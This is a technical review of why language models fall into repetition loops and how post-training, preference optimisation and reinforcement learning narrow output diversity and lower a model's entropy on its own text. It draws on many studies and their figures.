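Picking likely tokens explains why generated text is bland, but not why it keeps repeating one sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this repetition directly in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row. For "I love oranges", they compared the probability of "oranges" in the first copy with its probability in each later copy.

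A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens in the repeat. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. Strings of random words showed the same effect, but the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it and the repetition effect reinforce each other. Only 0.02 percent of sentences in the training text repeated the one before, so the model had few examples of this behaviour to learn from.

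The experimenters made the copies by hand, so the effect doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A model's own output matters because it is where the repetition comes from.

The usual explanation for these loops is a copying circuit. A transformer's attention mechanism consists of many small units called heads. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next there. After "Ms Okafor signed the lease. Ms", it raises the probability of "Okafor". Names and phrases recur in ordinary documents, so models learn to copy them during pretraining. In a loop, each repetition adds another earlier occurrence followed by the same next token.

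*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the extreme case, in which induction heads come to outweigh the other heads and the entropy of the next token collapses. Certain neurons further along in the network amplify the copying signal. The survey also describes loops with a different cause, in which attention falls back on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. This mechanism appears very early in training and doesn't need an earlier copy to start.

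Researchers disagree about why models copy so readily. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective, which they found gives too much probability to repeats and common words. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) instead points to the data, reporting that the share of repetitive words in the training text strongly influences looping. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the question is still open because researchers have to train their own models to establish a cause, so they test only a few, all trained in much the same way. The paper also cites evidence that induction heads form only if word pairs repeat often enough in the training data, so the two accounts may overlap.

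### How long a loop lasts

Whether a loop ends depends on how fast the chance of escape falls. Let $e_n$ be the probability that the model leaves the loop during repeat $n$. The chance that the loop lasts at least $m$ repeats is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{m} (1-e_n).$$

If loops have a constant 5 percent chance of ending at each repeat, 60 percent are still running after 10 repeats and 0.6 percent after 100. If the chance instead starts at one half and halves with each repeat, 50 percent of loops survive the first repeat, 37.5 percent the second and 32.8 percent the third. Few end after that, and 29 percent never end.

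| Chance of escape at successive repeats | Still running after 10 | After 100 | Running for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The middle row shows that a falling escape chance isn't enough to trap a model permanently. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that for samplers that change only the temperature, a loop can last forever if and only if the escape chances add up to a finite number. A loop can therefore last forever if the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, but not if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because that sum grows without limit.

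A model can leave a repetition loop at any token of the repeated text. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the chance of escape per repeat is 18 percent. At 0.999, it is 2 percent. Chen and Wang measured these probabilities on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating sentences up to 200 times. By the end, the median escape chance per repeat at temperature 1 ranged from about 10 percent in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.016 percent in Qwen3-8B.

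At the lower figure, a loop would run for more than 6,000 further repeats on average. A 3,000-token answer has room for only 150 repeats of a 20-token sentence, and 98 percent of loops would last through all 150. In practice, such a loop ends when the program cuts off the output.

### Samplers that remove the exit

Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave a loop. Suppose the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.95. A sampler that follows the model's probabilities leaves the loop at that point 5 percent of the time. A top-p sampler set to 90 percent always continues the loop, because this one token exceeds the threshold and every other token is discarded. Chen and Wang call such a position locked.

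In their test, a top-p setting of 90 percent locked between 71 and 100 percent of the repeated passages through the last ten repeats, depending on the model, while plain sampling locked none. Lowering the temperature makes locking easier. If the sampler first applies a temperature of 0.7, a token needs a probability of only 0.823 to lock.

Chen and Wang also let models write freely, with the settings their developers recommend, and counted loops of at least five consecutive repeats. Loops were rare in prose, at 0 percent for Qwen3-4B and 7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On structured output, such as tables, lists and JSON data, the rates were 21 and 16 percent, and between 1 and 34 percent for three other models. Structured text requires some repetition, so a loop can start from a correct pattern. Larger models also loop less. On a mixed set of prompts, a 35-billion-parameter model looped in 4.5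 percent of answers, compared with 15.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter one. The study did not cover the largest commercial models.

Locking accounts for only part of these loops. With no truncation and a temperature of 0.6, 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured answers looped until the length limit, close to the 59 with its default sampler. At temperature 1, 24 still looped, though none of Llama-3.1-8B's did. Sampling faithfully from a model's probabilities can therefore still produce a loop when earlier repeats make further repeats more likely. Those 24 answers are good evidence for feedback drift at the level of tokens, because the sampling settings did not raise the probability of already likely tokens.

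### Penalties and their costs

Developers often respond by penalising repetition. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token already used, before the sampler turns scores into probabilities. Tokens can still lock, but only at a higher original probability. With a penalty of 2 and top-p at 90 percent, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.985, and tokens in an established loop often exceed that. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77 percent of the test passages locked.

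A penalty that grows each time a word is used eventually ends every repetition loop, but it also penalizes words the text needs. With one such penalty, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43 percent of the requested list items, down from 66 percent.

A widely used alternative called DRY, for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token that would extend a repeat of earlier text, according to the length of the repeat. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang found that these resets allow short loops. Across six models, all 199 loops that appeared with DRY switched on consisted of stretches of at most seven tokens between such marks.

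They also added a penalty based on how often the same continuation had followed the same 24 tokens. Out of 1,800 structured answers from five models, 319 looped to the length limit with default settings, 150 with DRY alone, and none with both penalties.

DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 points, because derivations have to reuse expressions. In one case the model correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but then answered $(a+5)(a+2)$. When a user asked for a passage to appear several times, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90 percent to about 10 percent. Using the added term without DRY's length rule kept mathematics accuracy at its default level, and one answer in 1,800 looped until it reached the limit.

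*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in Google's Gemma 4 models. A strong penalty on repeated tokens led one model to invent a programming command, `writable!`, after it had used the real one, `writeln!`. Because the penalty is based on a count of earlier tokens, it makes correct repeats less likely as well as faulty ones.

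### Attention and single neurons

If feedback keeps a loop going, removing the repeated text should stop it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *LoopGuard*. They found that during a loop, some attention heads lock onto a narrow stretch of the most recent text. Their program detects this pattern and deletes the repeated stretch from the cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that attention reads. It keeps the opening instructions and a small sample of the rest.

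After the deletion, the share of runs that looped fell by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops under greedy decoding. Smaller models had collapsed sooner and more often. The deletion also removes some other text, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but it supports feedback drift more directly than a rising probability curve does.

Lazaridis and colleagues tried editing the network instead. Gemma 4 models often loop when asked for long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right, then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. The researchers ranked internal components by their estimated effect on the probability of the looping token, changed the highest-ranked ones, and checked whether complete answers still looped.

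In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated the loops on the original prompts. The intervention required three of the 430,080 neurons in the next-smallest model and 1,062 neurons in the 31-billion-parameter model. In the fourth model, which divides its work among many sub-networks called experts, the researchers switched off three experts. On new prompts and random seeds, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers across the four models, with no statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks.

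Still, these edits don't isolate a "loop neuron". The ranking was largely different when the researchers repeated it on other looping answers, even from the same prompt. For the model with experts, and for the smallest model when it reasoned before answering, the chosen edits did no better than comparable random ones. The edits weakened one way of getting stuck but didn't supply missing knowledge, and with a longer output limit the two larger models developed a different failure, in which they kept revising a fact they could not recall.

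### Reasoning models and the hard next step

Severe looping has returned in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and raising the temperature reduced looping.

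Several of the models were trained by distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the output of a larger teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers under greedy decoding, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the excess to errors in what the student learned. The student looped in 51 percent of its answers to hard problems and 13 percent of its answers to easy ones.

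The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on the problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

To find out how a learning error becomes a loop, the researchers built a small artificial task. A start point connects to a hub, five spokes lead out from the hub, and the goal is at the end of one spoke. A model reads the list of connections, the start and the goal, then writes a walk to the goal one point at a time. In the training walks, each move goes toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding, because the move toward the goal is the more probable one at every step.

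The hub is the difficult point. To choose correctly, the model must work out which spoke ends at the goal, and small transformers fail to learn this when the spokes are long. Returning to the start is easy to learn. Suppose the model can't tell the $n$ spokes apart. Training then minimises

$$-p\ln q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i,$$

where $p$ is the true probability of a return, $q_0$ the model's probability for a return, and $q_i$ its probability for spoke $i$. The minimum is at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$.

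With $p=0.3$ and five spokes, returning to the start has a probability of 0.3 and each spoke has a probability of 0.14. The total probability of moving forward is 0.7, but it is split five ways, so greedy decoding returns to the start. The same happens the next time it reaches the hub.

Pipis and colleagues call this behaviour risk aversion, although the calculation includes no penalty for risk. The model splits its probability among moves it can't distinguish, and the greedy rule then picks the one option whose probability isn't split.

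A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as the calculation predicts. Its greedy walks bounced between start and hub, and only 5.5 percent reached the goal, compared with the 20 percent expected from choosing a spoke at random. With shorter spokes, the model learned the right choice and stopped looping. The researchers then tested smaller networks on a version of this easier task. The 12-layer model averaged no returns from the hub, the two-layer model about 10, and the one-layer model about 53. The loop can therefore result from a task that is hard to learn or from a network that is too small.

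A higher temperature lets the model escape repetition loops, but it doesn't correct the model's failure to learn the route. In one version of the task, the training walks sometimes included wrong spokes. The model trained on these walks almost never reached the goal under greedy decoding, but reached it 72 percent of the time at temperature 1. Its walks at that temperature averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would need 24.6.

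### Loops from small errors that persist

Models can also loop when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk followed a randomly chosen spoke to its end and returned to the start if the spoke was wrong. The right probability for each spoke is 0.2. The trained model was off by only about 0.05, but the spoke with the highest probability at one visit to the hub usually had the highest probability at the next. Under greedy decoding, the most visited spoke received nearly 12 visits on average, and the model found the goal in 44 percent of walks. At higher temperatures it found the goal in about 99 percent, and its walks were as short as the ideal.

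Feedback does not fully explain this pattern. The model's second choice also stayed the same in 60 percent of consecutive pairs of visits, even though greedy decoding never added it to the history. A loop can therefore come from a fixed error that the model keeps making, without a steady fall in entropy.

When the researchers changed the training walks to make untried spokes slightly more likely, the model learned to avoid spokes it had already tried, and greedy decoding no longer produced loops. So training can teach a model to use its own history to avoid repeating itself.

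Pipis and colleagues then added the feedback by replacing just one training walk in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth between start and hub without stopping. The model's probability for another return climbed toward 1 as a loop went on, whereas without these examples it had stayed roughly constant.

An ideal learner would do the same. One round trip has a probability of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping walk, so each one multiplies the odds of a looping walk by almost five. By Bayes' rule, the probability of another return is 0.30 at the first visit to the hub, 0.60 after four returns and 0.96 after six. This inference is sound for a fixed text that someone else wrote, but it goes wrong when the model itself produced the returns, because its own greedy choices then count as evidence about whether the walk is a looping one.

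Real reasoning traces contain both factors. On a problem about pairing letters, the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. The researchers cut off its answer where the final loop began, then sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. The student reached a useful insight in one continuation and the teacher in 34, which suggests a learning error in the student.

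On another problem, the teacher recovered easily from the student's mistake when it took over early. When it took over later, after the student had been repeating itself for some time, all five of its greedy continuations fell into the student's loop. This is a single trace, but it suggests that enough repetition in the context can make a model continue a loop it would not have started.

### Retraining one token

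If a loop begins with a bad choice and feedback then sustains it, correcting that first choice should prevent most loops. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), from Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, describes a method based on this idea.

Liquid AI's program finds a passage that repeats at least four times and identifies the first token of the first repeat. Training then makes that token less likely and up to 20 plausible alternatives more likely, while keeping the model's other probabilities nearly fixed. Ordinary tokens such as "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait" started loops most often. The company's explanation is that these tokens are common continuations, and the model picks them when it is uncertain how to proceed.

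On hard mathematics and coding prompts, an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model looped in 10.2 percent of answers before this training and 1.4 percent after. For Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, the rate fell from 22.9 to 1 percent. Test scores also rose, although the training taught the models no new mathematics or code. Too much training created new loops, and a first round sometimes exposed other tokens that could start a loop.

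Before the training, a higher temperature improved the scores. Afterwards, both models did best at low temperatures, so much of the earlier benefit probably came from breaking loops. This fits Pipis and colleagues' view that temperature is a stopgap.

### Resetting leads back to the least predictable point

A verbatim loop makes upcoming text easy to predict, but it can't show that the model repeats itself for that reason, because the likeliest token in such a loop is also the one that leads to predictable text.

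In the hub-and-spoke task, greedy decoding repeatedly takes the student back to the hub, where its next move is hardest to predict. At the hub, the idealised student gives a return to the start a probability of 0.3 and each of the five spokes 0.14, so its next move has an entropy of 1.74 nats. Partway along a spoke, it chooses only between the next point and a return, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the entropy is 0.61 nats. A student that picked moves to make its future text predictable would enter a spoke and stay away from the hub. Greedy decoding instead picks the return to the start, the most probable single move, and the student then goes to the hub again.

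## How post-training narrows output and changes how models read their own text

Repetition loops happen within a single answer, but post-training can also make separate answers resemble one another, even when each reads well. Writers on language models have discussed this form of mode collapse since at least 2022, and Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human preferences reduced the diversity of models' output. A survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the collapse to training objectives that concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred answers.

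### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the effect on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They sampled 50 responses per request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then scored how similar pairs of responses were, with 1 as the maximum, using an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

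Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. More random sampling reduced the similarity only a little. At a temperature of 2, with a sampler that discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, 61 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

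These scores are hard to judge without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues' only baseline was pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs scored above 0.8, since answers to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. Neither team collected human answers, so the scores can't show that models vary less than people do.

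Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had found two groups of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some responses offered several metaphors. Two groups therefore poorly described the answers, but one image did dominate. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

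Both studies looked mainly at finished chat models, which can't show when the narrowing happened. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of Tulu-3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Each version continued a poem, and its diversity score was 100 percent minus the average similarity between its continuations. The score fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen answers. It fell further, to 10.8 percent, after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

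G. and Lindsey saw a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-70B. On all eight of their open requests, the post-trained version's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's.

Training a model to imitate chosen answers doesn't necessarily narrow its output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity toward the target. The result depends on the model and the dataset, so Tulu-3's large drop in diversity at this stage may be due more to its training examples than to imitation itself.

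### How a taste for familiar text narrows output

Preference training has a cause of narrowing that follows from its mathematics. The optimiser tries to raise a reward $r(y)$, which stands for how much people like answer $y$, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an answer under the reference model and $q(y)$ its probability under the trained model. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, training maximises

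$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Both sums run over the same answers, so they combine into

$$-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and a rescaled version of $p(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The whole expression is largest when the two match, so the best possible model is

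$$q^*(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of its reward. If all the answers have the same reward, the exponential cancels and the probabilities stay at their reference values, so the penalty alone doesn't narrow the output.

Now suppose that raters also like text that feels familiar. Zhang and colleagues model this by splitting the reward into the answer's real quality, $u(y)$, and a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

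$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\ln p(y).$$

Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$q^*(y)\propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or opening lines, the familiarity bonus tips the model toward the more familiar ones, though an answer that is much better than the others can still win on quality.

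For example, suppose four equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing by their sum, 0.1, gives new probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. Entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.89 nats. Two people who each ask for a joke now get the same one 49 percent of the time, up from 30 percent.

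The result is the same as sampling whole jokes at a temperature of one third, except that the change is in the model's weights, so a user who leaves the temperature at 1 still gets the narrower set of jokes.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and compared helpfulness with likelihood under two base models. The fitted values of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, so raters tended to prefer the likelier answer. But familiar phrasing may also be clearer, so some of this preference may reflect real quality.

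The data support the direction of the effect much better than its strength. These values don't measure the power, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If a reward equaled 0.57 times the per-token average, the power would be only about 1.06 for 100-token answers and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

Familiarity bias in preference data can't explain Tulu-3's first drop in diversity, from 45.4 to 20.8 percent, because the model had not yet been trained on preferences. It could explain the second drop, to 10.8 percent. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, since a larger sample only estimates the raters' shared taste more precisely. Using language models as raters may not help either, because they also tend to favour text they find easy to predict.

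The bias rewards answers that are themselves unsurprising, but not answers that make the user's next message or the result of a command easier to predict. It can therefore narrow a model's output without making the model seek predictability.

### Recovering the missing answers

Changing the prompt restores some of the variety. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for several answers and a probability for each. With ordinary prompting, one model kept beginning a story with a woman named Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

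On the Tulu-3 poems, this method kept diversity at around 30 percent throughout post-training, about two thirds of the base model's level. Human raters also found the outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), their ratings for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

The stated probabilities may not be what makes the method work. Just asking for five jokes scored 2.93 in the same human study. In tests on questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. Either way, the post-trained model can still produce the less common answers, so mode collapse under one prompt doesn't mean that training has erased them.

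### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can reduce entropy much further. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. When they did nothing to maintain entropy, it fell to nearly zero. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

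The two quantities followed a simple curve,

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is the test score, $H$ is the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. As entropy approaches zero, the score approaches a ceiling of $b-a$. A curve fitted to only the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

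It would be easy to conclude that a model has to become predictable in order to improve. To see why entropy falls, it helps to look at a single update. For each attempt at a problem, the training program computes an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. It then makes tokens in above-average attempts more likely. To a first approximation, and for one common idealisation of the update, the change in entropy is

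$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(a),A(a)\big),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$, $A(a)$ is its advantage and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Entropy falls if likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and rises if unlikely ones do.

The biased coin from earlier, with heads at 0.9 and an entropy of 0.325 nats, shows both cases. If training rewards heads and doubles the odds of heads, the probability of heads rises to 0.947 and entropy falls to 0.21 nats. If training instead rewards tails and doubles the odds of tails, the probability of heads falls to 0.82 and entropy rises to 0.47 nats. A model that is already fairly good at mathematics usually gives high probability to tokens that lead to correct answers, so it resembles the first case. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems.

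A very small share of tokens had an outsized effect. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance was 0.003, but in the top 0.02 percent of tokens it was 5.65. When Cui and colleagues held back the updates on such tokens, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary training, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8 to 52.2 percent. Adding a reward for entropy had not improved scores. Better reasoning therefore does not require near-zero entropy, though Cui and colleagues caution that other training set-ups have shown different patterns.

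### Falling entropy with random rewards

Some of the collapse comes from the training algorithm, regardless of which answers are correct. The most common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, use each batch of attempts for several updates, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes entropy collapse worse. To keep the model from changing too much, both algorithms use clipping, which ignores further pushes on a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent.

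The upper limit affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because its probability would exceed 1, so the limit never applies to it. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Upward clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens but not for the most likely token. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it stops training from lowering the probability of rare tokens further.

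Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving models random rewards, which can't favour correct or predictable answers. With both clipping limits at 20 percent, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Without the upper limit, entropy rose. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a network with random starting weights, where no token is much more likely than the others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that, in simulations of a choice between two options, random rewards without clipping restore entropy only when one option is already much more likely than the other.

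With real rewards, removing the upper clipping limit slowed the fall in entropy but did not reverse it. Across four mathematics tests, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5 to 58.5 percent, while its average success rate per attempt barely changed (38.0 and 38.2 percent). Ordinary clipping had removed some alternatives that led to correct answers.

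Entropy can fall even when the reward is pure noise, so a fall is poor evidence that training has made a model prefer predictability. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee correctness. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also more poorly calibrated, so their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right.

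### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Some experiments train models directly for low surprisal. The method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for having low entropy as it writes. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a related measure called self-certainty, which is high when the model's probabilities are far from an even spread over the vocabulary. These methods are appealing because they don't need an answer key. Models are often more confident when they are right, so their confidence may be able to replace one.

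A third reward, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested alongside these two measures, is the average log-probability of the model's own answer:

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. This is exactly minus the average surprisal, so it supplies the incentive to steer toward easy text that ordinary pretraining lacks.

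These methods can produce large gains. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks from 24.0 to 34.5 percent, compared with 36.1 percent for training with correct answers. The gain depended heavily on the model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 24.7 to 24.9 percent. These scores come from the checkpoint that did best in validation, so they don't reflect any later decline.

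In the *No Free Lunch* experiments, most base models improved for about 20 training steps and then got worse, some ending below where they had started, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Much of the early gain came from following the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. As training continued, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, became rarer, and in some runs the answers suddenly became much shorter. Models that had already been through instruction training gained little.

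Greater confidence can raise a model's accuracy without any new knowledge. Suppose a model faces four problems and splits its probability on each between the right answer and a single wrong one. It gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on three of the problems and 0.4 on the fourth, so its average accuracy is 55 percent. If training makes it always choose its favourite answer, it gets the first three right every time and the fourth wrong every time, and its accuracy rises to 75 percent. With just one problem of each kind, average accuracy would be 50 percent both before and after training.

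Rewarding a model's confidence is useful only if its most probable answers are usually right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that the base model must already give useful probability to good solutions, and that its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise describes these rewards as sharpening the model's initial distribution, with training that succeeds early and later collapses.

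Sharpening alone can't explain the worst failures. In the example, it would leave accuracy at 75 percent no matter how long training continued. But Lu and colleagues report that with continued Intuitor training, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. The models had evidently moved to text that they could easily write with confidence but that didn't solve the problems, as one would expect when training rewards only confidence.

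Lu and colleagues found that rewarding certainty only on the most confident tenth of a response's tokens gave quick gains followed by a steep decline, while rewarding it on the least confident tenth preserved more of the improvement. Their own method compares several levels of certainty, from the most confident tokens to the least, and rewards a response only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with this method averaged 39.2 percent at the end of training.

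These experiments show that developers can train a model to make its own text predictable even when this makes it do worse at its task. They don't show whether an agent trained this way would also make its surroundings predictable, because the models were solving written problems and everything they read after the question was their own text.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Post-training also changes how a model processes its input. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models predict more confidently when continuing their own text than someone else's. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. Chat replies also differ from web pages in subject, style and layout, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

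To isolate the effect of authorship, G. and Lindsey gave the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", to five post-trained models from different developers. Each model then read every model's answers, and the researchers recorded the reading model's average entropy per token. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, all five models should have had low entropy on them.

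They report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. In their comparison by size, however, models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no advantage on their own text, while those with around 70 billion showed an advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token.

Chat models receive markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Entropy was also lower when the same answers appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's turn or without markers. Within each format, Llama still had lower entropy on its own answers than on other answers. When the base version of Llama read the same texts, it did not respond differently to Llama's answers, and formatting had at most a modest effect.

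The checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, show when the effect appears.

| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After direct preference optimisation | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower in all three, with a wider gap |

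Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation can both use text that the model didn't write, so a model can acquire the effect without training on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns may make a model more confident in those turns. Its replies would then contain more unsurprising tokens, which could lower the entropy of what follows.

They describe the effect as the model implicitly recognizing its own text. But they measured only that predictions become more confident, which could happen because the style is familiar. When they told all five models to write as pirates, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate answers. In a separate test that varied Llama's persona, entropy was lowest when Llama both wrote and read as its default assistant persona.

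This swap of authors is an important control for feedback drift, but it compares average entropy and doesn't show entropy falling as the text gets longer.

### What happens when the reply goes off course

A post-trained model often chooses the subject of a reply before writing the first word. G. and Lindsey interfered with this choice by starting Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's reply with "Haggis is" after a request either to describe haggis or to think of any food. The model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open request, when it would probably have chosen another food. The same happened in all eight subject areas. The base model's entropy was lower after the open request, perhaps because the model had not yet chosen a subject and the opening narrowed the options.

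When asked, the post-trained model could also report that someone else had written the opening. This ability seems to work differently from the entropy effect. The researchers replaced the model's stored record of the open request with the record of the specific one, so the planted opening fitted the request. In five subject areas, the model's probability of reporting a planted opening fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 or less. When they transferred only the part of the change that carried information about entropy and surprise, the model's answer stayed the same. Asking a model who wrote a text therefore can't replace measuring the model's entropy on that text.

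### The effect of one surprising token

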